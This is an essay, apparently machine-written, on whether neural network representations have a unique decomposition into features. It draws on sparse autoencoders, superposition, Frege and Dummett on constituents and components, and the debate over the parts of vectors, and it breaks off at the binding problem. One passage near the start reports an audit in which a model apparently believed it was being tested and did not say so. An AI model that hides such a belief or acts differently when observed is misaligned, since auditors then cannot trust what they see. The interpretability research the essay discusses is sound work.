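# Uniqueness of Compositional Decomposition in Learned AI Representations

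## What would it mean for a representation to have only one decomposition?

A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns each input into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Each list is a representation of the input, but a person can't interpret it number by number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, try to split a representation into meaningful parts, such as one for dogs and another for jumping. This split is called a decomposition. The question of uniqueness is whether a representation has one correct decomposition or several equally good ones.

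*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network encodes "dogs" as [2.0, −0.3], "jump" as [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. But [1.0, 1.0] + [1.6, 0.5] also equals [2.6, 1.5]. Any vector could be the first part if the second were chosen to make up the difference, so the sum alone doesn't determine which pair produced it.

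Encoding more sentences does not by itself make the decomposition unique. Suppose the network encodes thousands of sentences, each with one noun and one verb. Add [−1.0, 1.3] to every noun vector and subtract it from every verb vector. "Dogs" becomes [1.0, 1.0], "jump" becomes [1.6, 0.5], and every sentence keeps the same vector. The two accounts give different vectors only for an input that breaks the pattern, such as the bare command "Jump!", which is [0.6, 1.8] in the original account and [1.6, 0.5] in the shifted one. Uniqueness therefore depends on the range of inputs and on what one assumes a part to be, as well as on the vector.

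Uniqueness matters to anyone who acts on an explanation of a model, because investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, text explanations of the model's representations suggested that it sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so. If another explanation fits the same representations equally well and includes no such belief, the finding may reflect the auditors' method more than the model.

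### Vectors, features and directions

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. An activation vector is the list of a layer's activations for one input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, so the two-number vectors above are points on a plane. In large models, the vectors typically contain thousands of numbers.

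The individual numbers in a representation make poor parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. In some places inside a network, the coordinates are also arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this for the vectors that stand for words. Multiplying them by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the weights that come next produces a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Any explanation of such a representation that relies on its individual coordinates therefore depends on an arbitrary choice.

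Researchers look for features instead. "Feature" can mean either a property of the input that the network represents or the direction in the vector space that represents it, and neither sense has an agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat" does, although it seems to be a mixture. If a feature is a property that people understand, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered but people have not. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally influence that concept in the model's behaviour. Whether a network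 has only one list of features depends partly on which definition one uses.

Most current methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions and that a representation is a sum of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

where f(x) is the representation of the input x, each a is a fixed direction, and each z is the amount of that feature in x. If a₁ is the direction for cats, z₁ is large when the text is about cats and zero when it is not.

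The idea became popular through word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models assign to single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". It is less clear how far such regularities extend. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this form but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes a plane and not a single direction. This is already a small failure of uniqueness, because the network determines the plane, but any two perpendicular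 axes in it describe an even circle equally well, so the researcher has to choose the axes.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose a network has no more feature directions than its space has dimensions, and no direction is a combination of the others. Then only one combination of the directions gives back a given vector, so anyone who knows the directions can work out the amount of each. But networks seem to use many more directions than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called this superposition and produced it in small networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When most features were present in most inputs, the networks put the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with the directions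 forming a pentagon.

Overlapping directions interfere, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This is tolerable when features are rare, because few are active at once and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors. Large spaces also help. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis about large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features.

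Under superposition, a representation can have several decompositions even when all the feature directions are known. Suppose the pentagon has one direction along the horizontal axis, and at most two features can be active, each in a positive amount. Three pairs then give the vector [2.6, 1.5] exactly: the directions at 0° and 72°, those at 0° and 144°, and those at 72° and −72°. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries (lists of available directions), two procedures can rebuild the data with the same accuracy and still pick different entries for some inputs. Even more decompositions are possible when the dictionary is also unknown, because many dictionaries can reproduce the same data, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out.

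### How a sparse autoencoder picks its parts

The standard tool for finding unknown directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder multiplies the vector x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. This gives a long list of amounts, f, with one amount for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each direction by its amount, adds up the results together with another offset, and so produces the rebuilt vector x̂. A dictionary entry together with the rule for when it is active is called a latent. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets, over a large body of text, to make this quantity small:

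‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The reconstruction term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term S(f) grows as more latents activate or as they activate more strongly, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ leads to fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction.

Ideally S would count the active latents, but a count changes in whole-number jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so the original design uses the sum of the amounts instead. Halving every amount and doubling the length of every direction would lower this penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, so designers fix the length of every direction at one. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an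 early OpenAI language model, whose dictionaries range from 768 to 98,304 entries, with only 35 to 44 latents active at a time on average.

In the pentagon, the vector alone allows several decompositions, but the sparsity term penalizes the sum of the amounts and so selects the pair at 0° and 72°. That pair's amounts add up to about 3.7, against 7.2 and 8.4 for the two alternatives. (A real encoder only approximates this search because it has a single pass.) The selection is correct if the network itself uses few features in small amounts, but this is an assumption, and a low penalty is no evidence for it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) doubt that sparsity reliably indicates even that features are intelligible, let alone that they are the ones the network uses. They also point out that SAEs lose a lot of information, since GPT-4 predicted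 text only about as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute when reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE replaced the original vectors.

### When two decompositions disagree

Two researchers who decompose the same representation might get different lists of parts. The lists can differ in four ways, some more serious than others.

Any sensible definition of uniqueness allows two decompositions to differ in order, scale and sign. One may list "dogs" as entry 17 and the other as entry 4,002, or one may record [2.0, −0.3] as twice [1.0, −0.15] and the other as minus two times [−1.0, 0.15]. Theorists call a decomposition identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it apart from such differences. For Barez and colleagues, this means that the method recovers the true features, if there are any. Nelson and colleagues require only that independent training runs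 agree up to order and sign, because nobody has the true features to compare with. They call this a "bare minimum" for SAEs that people use to steer or oversee a model. Agreement between runs does not prove that the shared answer is true, but wide disagreement means that the method does not reliably find the true features.

The lists may also differ in how finely they divide a representation. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine, one per combination, and describe the same figure with a single "blue square" latent, which the sparsity term rewards. The two descriptions are compatible, because the "blue square" direction is the sum of the other two, but they challenge the idea of a privileged level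 at which some parts are basic and the rest are compounds. The philosopher Michael Dummett drew a similar distinction between constituents, from which a whole is built, and components, into which it may be divided in various ways.

A disagreement about the parts at the same grain is harder to dismiss. For example, [2.0, −0.3] + [0.6, 1.8] and [1.0, 1.0] + [1.6, 0.5] have the same sum, but neither list refines the other. Elhage and colleagues' mixtures are of this kind, since the directions "cat" and "car" can be rebuilt exactly from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", and vice versa. Peng and colleagues offer a reason to prefer the ordinary pair. Suppose someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk coins the word "sidewalktree" for the view. To mention a tree that stands alone, this person needs a second word, "nosidewalk", and must use both. This vocabulary is as large as one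 with "tree" and "sidewalk", but its description of a lone tree is longer. This is a good argument as long as lone trees occur. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, "sidewalktree" would give the shorter description, and nothing in the data would count against it.

Finally, two decompositions may make incompatible claims about how the network computes. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction in the model's vectors, identified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so the two carry the same information. However, they conflict as claims about what a later layer can read off in one linear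 step, and the probe results support "mine" and "yours". In a case like this there may well be a single right answer, but a decomposition that reconstructs the vectors well could still miss it. To find it, researchers need evidence about how the network uses its vectors. Causal interventions can provide this by changing part of the internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

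Leask and colleagues use the term "canonical units" for a set of parts that would settle these disputes. The set must be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with no feature missing; and atomic, so that none of its members divides further. These conditions are hard to meet even for the coloured shapes. The nine combined latents are not atomic, since "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". The list of six would be incomplete without "triangle". Even the full six are not unique if every figure has exactly one colour and one shape, because adding any fixed vector to all three colours and subtracting it from all three shapes leaves all nine figures unchanged. Only the differences between two colours or two shapes, such as blue minus red, are fixed. A patch of colour with no shape would remove this ambiguity, as "Jump!" did for the verbs. In real models nobody can list the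 features beforehand. Leask and colleagues found that their SAEs were neither complete nor atomic, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

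## What is the difference between a constituent and a component?

Michael Dummett (1925–2011) drew the distinction to resolve an apparent contradiction in the work of Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), the German logician whose system is the basis of modern logic. Frege used "thought" to mean the part of a sentence's content that can be true or false, not an event in someone's mind. Different people can therefore grasp the same thought, and different sentences can express it. Frege held that "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" express one thought, because the choice between them does not affect whether what is said is true. He often wrote that the same thought can be divided into parts in several ways. But he also wrote that the parts of a thought match the parts of a sentence, which suggests that there is only one correct way to divide it.

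### One sentence, several predicates

In the *Begriffsschrift* (1879), Frege replaced the grammarian's division of a sentence into subject and predicate with the mathematician's division into function and argument. A function is a rule that turns one thing, its argument, into another, its value. *The Decomposition of Thought* (Bice, 2023) gives the example of 16, which is the value of x² for the argument 4 and also the value of 4ˣ for the argument 2, so one cannot tell from the value alone which function and argument produced it.

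Frege applied this to language by treating one name in a sentence as replaceable. That name is the argument, and the rest of the sentence, with a gap where the name stood, is the function. Take his example "Hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide." If "hydrogen" is the argument, the function is "( ) is lighter than carbon dioxide". If "carbon dioxide" is the argument, the function is "hydrogen is lighter than ( )", or more naturally "( ) is heavier than hydrogen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy*, Frege regarded these as alternative ways of analysing a single content.

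"Cato killed Cato", about the Roman senator who took his own life, contains the same name twice and so allows more choices.

| What is replaceable | Predicate | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first "Cato" | killed Cato | Someone killed Cato |
| The second "Cato" | Cato killed | Cato killed someone |
| Both, always by the same name | killed himself | Someone killed himself |
| Both, independently | killed [ ] | Someone killed someone |

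Frege listed only the first three. Bermúdez, in *Frege on Thoughts and Their Structure*, adds the last and attributes its omission to an oversight. The predicate "( ) killed himself" also fits "Cassius killed Cassius" but not "Brutus killed Caesar", although all these sentences use the same verb.

Frege generalized the point in an 1882 letter, probably to the philosopher Anton Marty, in a passage quoted in *The Composition of Fregean Thoughts* (Hodes, 1982). The inequality 3 > 2 can be read as being about 2, with the predicate "smaller than 3"; about 3, with the predicate "greater than 2"; or about the pair, with the relation of the greater to the smaller. Frege denied that any of these divisions is objectively prior to the others.

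### Why an inference may need several divisions

Some valid arguments are impossible to follow for anyone who divides each sentence in only one way. One of Dummett's examples starts from the premise "If anyone killed Brutus, then he was an honourable man." Add the premise "Brutus killed Brutus", and it follows that Brutus was an honourable man. The argument has an intermediate step:

If Brutus killed Brutus, then Brutus was an honourable man.

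We have to divide this sentence into the name "Brutus" and the predicate "If killed Brutus, then was an honourable man" to see that it follows from the general premise, because the premise is that this predicate is true of everyone. We have to divide it differently to get from the sentence to the conclusion, into "Brutus killed Brutus" and "Brutus was an honourable man", joined by "if … then". Neither division is enough for the whole argument. Bice adds that the two divisions have different logical forms. On the first, the sentence is a simple statement about Brutus, and on the second it is a conditional containing two statements.

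The inference from "a > b" and "b > c" to "a > c" also depends on dividing the premises in the right way. Suppose we divide them into "( ) is greater than b", said of a, and "( ) is greater than c", said of b. Then b is part of the predicate in the first premise, and nothing connects it to the b that the second premise is about. *Analysis, Decomposition, and Unity in Wittgenstein's Tractatus* (Spinney, 2022) explains that the inference becomes visibly valid only when we treat "greater than" as a relation with two gaps. Bertrand Russell emphasized this point when he criticized the older logic, which recognized only subjects and predicates.

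Dividing a sentence in a new way can also produce a new concept. Someone who understands "Cato killed Cato" and "Cassius killed Cassius", and notices what they have in common, acquires the concept of suicide. Frege had this in mind when he wrote that he started from judgements and got his concepts by taking those judgements apart.

### Building blocks

Frege had a good reason to say that thoughts also have fixed parts. Speakers constantly understand sentences that are new to them because they know the words and the ways of combining them. In a 1914 lecture text, Frege explained this by comparing the parts of thoughts to building blocks that correspond to groups of sounds.

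Frege called the building blocks senses. "Austin" and "the capital of Texas" refer to the same city, but a person can understand both expressions without knowing this. From cases like this, Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. A person who understands an expression grasps its sense, and the sense of a whole sentence is a thought.

In *The Interpretation of Frege's Philosophy* (1981), Dummett argued that Frege's remarks assume two different relations between a whole and its parts. A country can be divided into regions in different ways for different purposes, and no division is the best one. A molecule consists of particular atoms, and an account that lists other atoms is wrong. Frege wrote as if thoughts were like both countries and molecules, but they cannot be like both. If the thought that hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide is like a molecule and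 has a part for "lighter", it has no part for "heavier", so "Carbon dioxide is heavier than hydrogen" must express a different thought. But Frege said that the two sentences have the same content.

Different functions and arguments can yield the same value, so treating a thought as the value of a function explains why it can be divided in several ways, like a country. It does not explain how a thought could be built from parts, like a molecule. The function "the capital of" gives Stockholm for Sweden, but Sweden is not a part of Stockholm, as Frege pointed out in 1919. If a thought is merely the value of a function, it is unclear why he would speak of building blocks.

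### Dummett's two procedures

Dummett's solution was that Frege had two procedures in mind. Analysis identifies the constituents of a thought and how they fit together, and each thought has only one analysis. Decomposition, in Dummett's narrow use of the word, picks out a pattern that the thought shares with other thoughts. It yields components, and a thought has as many decompositions as it has such patterns.

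Philosophers use "analysis" and "decomposition" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "decomposition" for what Dummett calls analysis, because the word suggests a unique end product much more strongly than "analysis" does. It treats the division into function and argument as a form of analysis. Bice uses the two words interchangeably because he rejects the distinction. A philosopher who writes that thoughts have many analyses may therefore agree with one who writes that they have only one.

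Analysis explains how we grasp a thought, while decomposition explains how we recognize inferences. To understand "Cato killed Cato", a person has to grasp the senses of "Cato" and "killed" and know what the word order means, but doesn't need the concept of suicide. Decomposition comes after analysis, since we can find a pattern only in sentences that we already understand. This is how Dummett reconciles Frege's claim that judgements come before concepts with the fact that we understand sentences through their words.

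Dummett also argued that a component is not literally a part. "Brutus killed Brutus" and "Cassius killed Cassius" share the predicate "( ) killed himself". But the only word they have in common is "killed", which also occurs in "Brutus killed Caesar", where the predicate does not apply. The predicate is therefore a feature that the first two sentences share. Spinney borrows a comparison from the philosopher José Zalabardo, who points out that people can share a height or a hobby without being made of heights and hobbies.

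Logicians still use the distinction. Trueman (2025), in *Determinate Compositionality*, gives a grammar for elementary logic that builds a sentence like "Cato killed Cato" directly from a simple two-place predicate and two names. The grammar forms predicates such as "( ) killed himself" later, by deleting names from a finished sentence, and uses them only to combine with words like "everybody". Trueman notes that this gives the constituents in Dummett's sense, and that he could have written the rules so that complex predicates combine with names.

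Frege's own rules allow the same formula to be constructed in more than one way. *The Functional Composition of Sense* (Pickel 2021) shows this with identity statements. For example, we can form "7 = 7" by putting "7" into "( ) = 7", or by putting it into both gaps of "( ) = ( )" at once, and the same works for any other name. The two predicates mean different things, since the first is true only of 7 and the second is true of everything. Whether a formula has a unique construction therefore depends on the grammar, and a logician can choose a grammar that guarantees one. We can't choose the grammar of thoughts, so for them Dummett has to rely on his claim that there is one set of senses that everyone who grasps the thought must grasp.

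### Lighter than, heavier than

The hydrogen example is the hardest test for Dummett. He can say that "( ) is lighter than carbon dioxide" and "( ) is heavier than hydrogen" are only components, because a single analysis, into hydrogen, carbon dioxide and a relation between them, underlies both. But it is not clear whether that relation is "lighter than", which holds between hydrogen and carbon dioxide in that order, or its converse, "heavier than", which holds between them in the opposite order. If "Hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide" and "Carbon dioxide is heavier than hydrogen" express the same thought, that thought appears to have two ultimate analyses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection.

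The problem arises for only some pairs of rival divisions. We can divide "John loves Mary" into "John" and "( ) loves Mary", or into "Mary" and "John loves ( )", but dividing further gives the same three pieces either way: John, Mary and loving. Dummett can accept any number of divisions like these. With "lighter than" and "heavier than", there is no obvious way to reach common pieces by dividing further.

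One reply is that there is only one relation, which we can look at from either end. Hodes imagines an opponent who compares it to a pencil with a point at one end and an eraser at the other, which remains the same pencil whichever way we turn it. Hodes answers that "lighter than" and "heavier than" definitely do not refer to the same thing, so the thought must contain one of these relations, both or neither. If it contains both, it has several compositions, and if it contains only one, we need a reason for favoring that one. The opponent supports the remaining option, neither, with only the pencil metaphor. The idea may not be hopeless, because the thought could contain a relation of difference in weight that has no direction, plus something that puts hydrogen at the light end and carbon dioxide at the heavy end. But this requires a new kind of constituent, and it no longer matches the words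 of either sentence.

Some linguists derive the passive "Mary is loved by John" from the active "John loves Mary" and not the other way round, which gives a reason to privilege the active sentence. Hodes thinks such a derivation is less plausible for "lighter" and "heavier", where neither sentence looks like a transformation of the other.

Dummett's more radical option is to deny that the sentences express the same thought. In his later work he defended a rule, which Bermúdez calls Principle K, that two sentences cannot express the same thought if one involves a concept that the other does not. The hydrogen and carbon dioxide sentences would then express two thoughts, each with one analysis. These thoughts would still have a great deal in common, since they must be true or false together. But accepting the rule means rejecting what Frege repeatedly said about active and passive sentences.

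A defender of Dummett could also concede the point but reply that the analysis might be unique apart from the choice between a relation and its converse, just as a measured position is unique apart from the choice of which direction counts as positive. Anyone who has the concept "lighter than" can define "heavier than" by swapping its two places, and vice versa. This reply seems reasonable for cases like hydrogen, but it does not help where the alternative divisions involve different kinds of things.

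That defence covers a relation and its converse, and no more. Frege's work on arithmetic contains pairs of sentences that are much further apart.

### Parallel lines and prime numbers

In 1884 Frege proposed that "Line a is parallel to line b" and "The direction of a is the same as the direction of b" have the same content, divided in two ways. Only the second sentence mentions directions. Frege hoped to introduce numbers in a similar way, by recasting "There are just as many Fs as Gs" as "The number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs."

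Hodes argues that Frege's whole project required some thoughts to be composed in more than one way. Frege wanted the truths of arithmetic to be truths of logic, and he also wanted numbers to be objects. In logical terms, "2 + 5 = 7" amounts to the claim that if exactly two things are F, exactly five are G and nothing is both, then exactly seven are F or G. The equation refers to numbers as objects, but this claim does not. Hodes reasons that Frege could achieve both aims only if the claim and the equation express the same thought, composed in two quite different ways.

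This is a strong argument about what Frege needed, but the evidence for what he believed is weaker. Bermúdez points out that Frege went on to say the method did not yield a satisfactory concept of direction or number, and turned to explicit definitions instead. Bice, who is sympathetic to multiple decompositions, finds it unclear whether Frege still accepted the parallel lines example after he distinguished sense from reference.

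Dummett uses Principle K to conclude that the two sentences in each of these pairs express different thoughts, because the second involves a new concept. The philosopher David Bell objected that the principle distinguishes too many thoughts. For example, "13 is greater than 1, and any number that divides 13 is either 13 or 1" only spells out what "prime" means in "13 is prime," yet by Principle K the two sentences express different thoughts. Dummett accepted this consequence, but Bell found it absurd and proposed separating thoughts from the senses of sentences, so that a thought has no intrinsic structure. Bell's proposal removes the contradiction, but it also removes the building blocks that were supposed to explain how we understand new sentences.

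Bermúdez tries to keep the structure of thoughts fixed by letting one sentence express several thoughts. In his view "Cato killed Cato" can express four thoughts, one for each row of the table, each with its own fixed structure. They are always true or false together, and only one of them is necessary for understanding the sentence. The long sentence about 13 can likewise express either a compound thought or the simple thought that 13 is prime, so Principle K no longer separates it from "13 is prime". Bermúdez admits that Frege never said this and that it may amend Frege's doctrine. It also conflicts with Frege's statements that one thought, and not just one sentence, can be divided in several ways.

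Hodes had already argued that multiplying thoughts in this way has no limit. We can read "Socrates is wise" both as a claim about Socrates, that he is wise, and as a claim about wisdom, that it is among Socrates's properties. We can repeat this step at every higher level, so the sentence would express infinitely many thoughts. The objection is a difficulty for Bermúdez but not for Dummett, who can treat the extra readings as components of a single thought.

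### Can a whole have several sets of building blocks?

Bice thinks there was never a contradiction to remove. Dummett assumed that anything made of building blocks is made of only one set of them, but Bice cites passages in which Frege says otherwise about wholes in general. The parts of a regiment may be its battalions, companies or soldiers. A chair consists of pieces of wood and equally of molecules or atoms. In 1906 Frege applied this to thoughts, writing that we can see the same thought as put together out of parts in different ways. He also warned that thoughts are timeless and that nobody literally assembles them.

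The remark of 1906 is good evidence for Bice's reading. The regiment and the chair help him less, because their divisions fit inside one another. Battalions consist of companies and companies consist of soldiers, so someone who believes in ultimate constituents can name the soldiers. A better example for Bice is the line, which he uses to show that a thing can have a structure without having a privileged division. We can cut a line at any point, and each piece can be divided again, so the different divisions have no smallest pieces in common. Frege wrote in 1895 that we need not assume indivisible parts, although he was writing about parts and wholes in general. Dummett would dispute that thoughts are like lines in this respect, since a person who understands a sentence knows only finitely many words.

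Pickel reaches a similar conclusion from Frege's theory of belief reports. "Ben believes that Austin is hot" may be true while "Ben believes that the capital of Texas is hot" is false, even though Austin is the capital of Texas. Frege inferred that words inside a belief report refer to their usual senses. He also held that the reference of a complex expression is the value of a function for an argument. Inside the report, then, "is hot" must refer to a function that turns the sense of "Austin" into the thought that Austin is hot. Since "is hot" refers there to its usual sense, that sense is a function and the thought is its value. Sentences with different structures may therefore express the same thought, just as x² for the argument 4 and 4ˣ for the argument 2 both yield 16.

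The argument shows only that this is possible. Some functions never give the same value for two different inputs, and Pickel grants that his view is compatible with a strict match between sentences and thoughts. Dummett anticipated the argument and blocked it by changing Frege's theory, so that a predicate inside a belief report refers to a function associated with its sense instead of the sense itself. Pickel replies that this amends Frege rather than interpreting him. He adds that Frege wrote only that sentences match thoughts "by and large", which would be an odd concession if the match were part of what a thought is.

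Other scholars side with uniqueness. Sterrett (2004), in *How Many Thoughts Can Fit in the Form of a Proposition?*, argues that Frege eventually held that, ideally, exactly one canonical sentence expresses each thought. Landini (1996), in *Decomposition and Analysis in Frege's Grundgesetze*, develops Dummett's proposal by representing complex senses as having a determinate internal structure that yields distinct decompositions. If this works, the many decompositions follow from the one structure and do not conflict with it. Pickel objects that Landini relies heavily on a notion of "mutual satisfaction" that Pickel cannot find in Frege.

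### The distinction without Frege

James Levine has argued that Dummett's distinction fits Russell and not Frege. In a 1913 manuscript, Russell defined analysis as discovering the constituents of a complex and how they are combined, which is close to what Dummett meant by "analysis". Ludwig Wittgenstein, who learned from both Frege and Russell, wrote in the *Tractatus* that "a proposition has one and only one complete analysis". He could not give a single example of the simple objects at which such an analysis would end, and he later abandoned this view.

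Spinney defends the distinction whether or not Frege held it. Anything made of parts has an analysis, and anything with features that other things share has decompositions in Dummett's sense, so the distinction is not limited to language. This leaves open whether vectors have constituents. Frege's silence is therefore a reason to doubt Dummett's reading of him, but not to doubt that some parts are constituents and others only components.

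Applying the distinction requires a way to tell constituents from components. Bermúdez suggests looking at people's abilities. A child may pair off cups with saucers and see that there are just as many of one as of the other before being able to think about numbers. This is evidence that the concept of number is not a constituent of the thought that there are just as many cups as saucers, and it does not depend on the grammar of any sentence. However, the test is inconclusive when someone understands the long sentence about 13 but not "13 is prime". The two thoughts may have different constituents, or the person may not have learned the abbreviation "prime".

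## Can a vector have constituents, or only components?

A written sentence contains its words, so anyone who copies out "dogs jump" also copies "dogs". In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector [2.6, 1.5] represents "dogs jump" and [2.0, −0.3] represents "dogs". The first vector does not contain the second in the way the sentence contains the word, since neither 2.0 nor −0.3 occurs in it. It is the sum of the "dogs" vector and another vector, but it is also the sum of many other pairs. Whether "dogs" is a constituent of the vector, or only a component that researchers can choose to separate out, depends on what it takes for a vector to have a part.

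Dummett's distinction between constituents and components was about thoughts. The people who argued about the parts of vectors used other terms, so applying his to vectors is an analogy. Technical writers also use the two words loosely. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) lists a method's advantages, and one item mentions extracting the "components" of a structure while another mentions extracting its "constituents." Both words refer to the same things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) uses both words for what an SAE might find. In mathematics, "component" can also mean one of the numbers in a vector.

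### Parts that occur whenever the whole does

The strictest test of whether something counts as a part comes from a dispute over whether neural networks could model the mind. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human mental abilities come in related groups. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that mental representations have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.

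Two years later Fodor and Brian McLaughlin spelled out what they meant by a part. In the condition Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, one expression is a "classical constituent" of another only if a token of the first occurs whenever a token of the second does. A token is a concrete occurrence, such as a mark on paper or a state of a network. The formula "(A & B)" meets the condition for "A", because nobody can write the formula without writing an "A". Fodor and McLaughlin thought that Smolensky's vectors failed it, because the vectors for the parts need never occur in the network. They argued that something that doesn't occur can't cause anything, so it would be "a miracle" if the network's behaviour nevertheless depended on those parts.

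The condition works well for formulas but gives odd results for vectors. Suppose a network represents pairs of letters with two neurons, using the numbers A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, with the first letter in the first neuron. The pair CA is then (3, 1), and each letter meets the condition because it has its own neuron. Now replace every vector (x, y) with (x + y, x − y).

| Pair | First and second letter | Sum and difference |
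|---|---|---|
| CA | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| AC | (1, 3) | (4, −2) |
| BB | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| CC | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |

No information is lost, since half the sum of the new numbers gives the first letter and half their difference gives the second. But in (4, 2) no neuron has an activation of 3 or 1, so the letters now fail the test, while their sum and difference pass it. Changing the coordinates has replaced one set of classical constituents with another, and in some parts of a network the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

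Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that a token need not be the state of a single neuron. Half the total activation of the two neurons is also a physical fact about the network, and it equals 3 whenever the first letter is C. On this reading, C occurs in (4, 2). The reply is legitimate because, as Aydede notes, whoever sets up a notation chooses which physical features make something count as a given symbol. However, it makes the test easy enough that the sum and the difference pass too, which means the test no longer distinguishes between the two sets.

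### Parts that a procedure can recover

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought the classical condition was too narrow. What he called functional compositionality requires general and reliable procedures for building a whole from its parts and recovering them, but the parts don't have to occur in the whole. Aydede's example is Gödel numbering, which encodes formulas as single numbers. A simple version for letter pairs raises 2 to the first letter's position in the alphabet and 3 to the second's, then multiplies the results. CA becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and AC becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54. The numeral 24 contains neither a 3 nor a 1. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so anyone who knows the scheme can recover CA from 24.

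Fodor and McLaughlin claimed that Smolensky's vectors merely represent things that have parts, without having parts themselves. Aydede thinks there is no real difference between the two. A notation for logic needs distinct basic symbols, rules that give a distinct result for each combination, and a procedure for undoing those rules. The basic symbols don't have to occur inside the results, so a number such as 24 in a scheme like Gödel's has structure as genuinely as an ordinary formula does.

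Aydede grants that Fodor and McLaughlin's real worry was about causes, and there is some experimental evidence on this point. Chalmers (1990) built 125 active sentences from five names and five verbs, along with their passive forms. He used one network to compress each sentence into a single vector, and trained a second network to turn the vectors of 70 active sentences into the vectors of their passive forms. The second network then converted the other 55 correctly, without first unpacking any vector into words.

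This is good evidence that a network can respond to structure in a vector whose parts do not occur separately, but the task was easy. Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic*, reports Robert Hadley's later finding that every word had very likely appeared during training in every position it could occupy. Words of the same class also shared a feature in Chalmers's vectors, which the network could use.

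The two-neuron example shows how such processing can work. To turn CA into AC, a network that uses sums and differences needs only to flip the sign of the second number, changing (4, 2) to (4, −2). This gives the right answer for every pair of letters, though no neuron ever holds the value of a letter. The example also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to treat the letters as the constituents, because the plainest description of this step mentions only the sum, which stays the same, and the difference, which changes sign.

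Functional compositionality is too weak a test to establish uniqueness. The letters pass it, and so do the sum and the difference, because a procedure recovers either set exactly. Phillips notes in passing that the decomposition of vectors into structural components is in general "not uniquely determinable".

### The binding problem and tensor products

If a network only added up word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because order doesn't affect a sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. To distinguish such cases, a network has to bind each element to its position as well as record which elements are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

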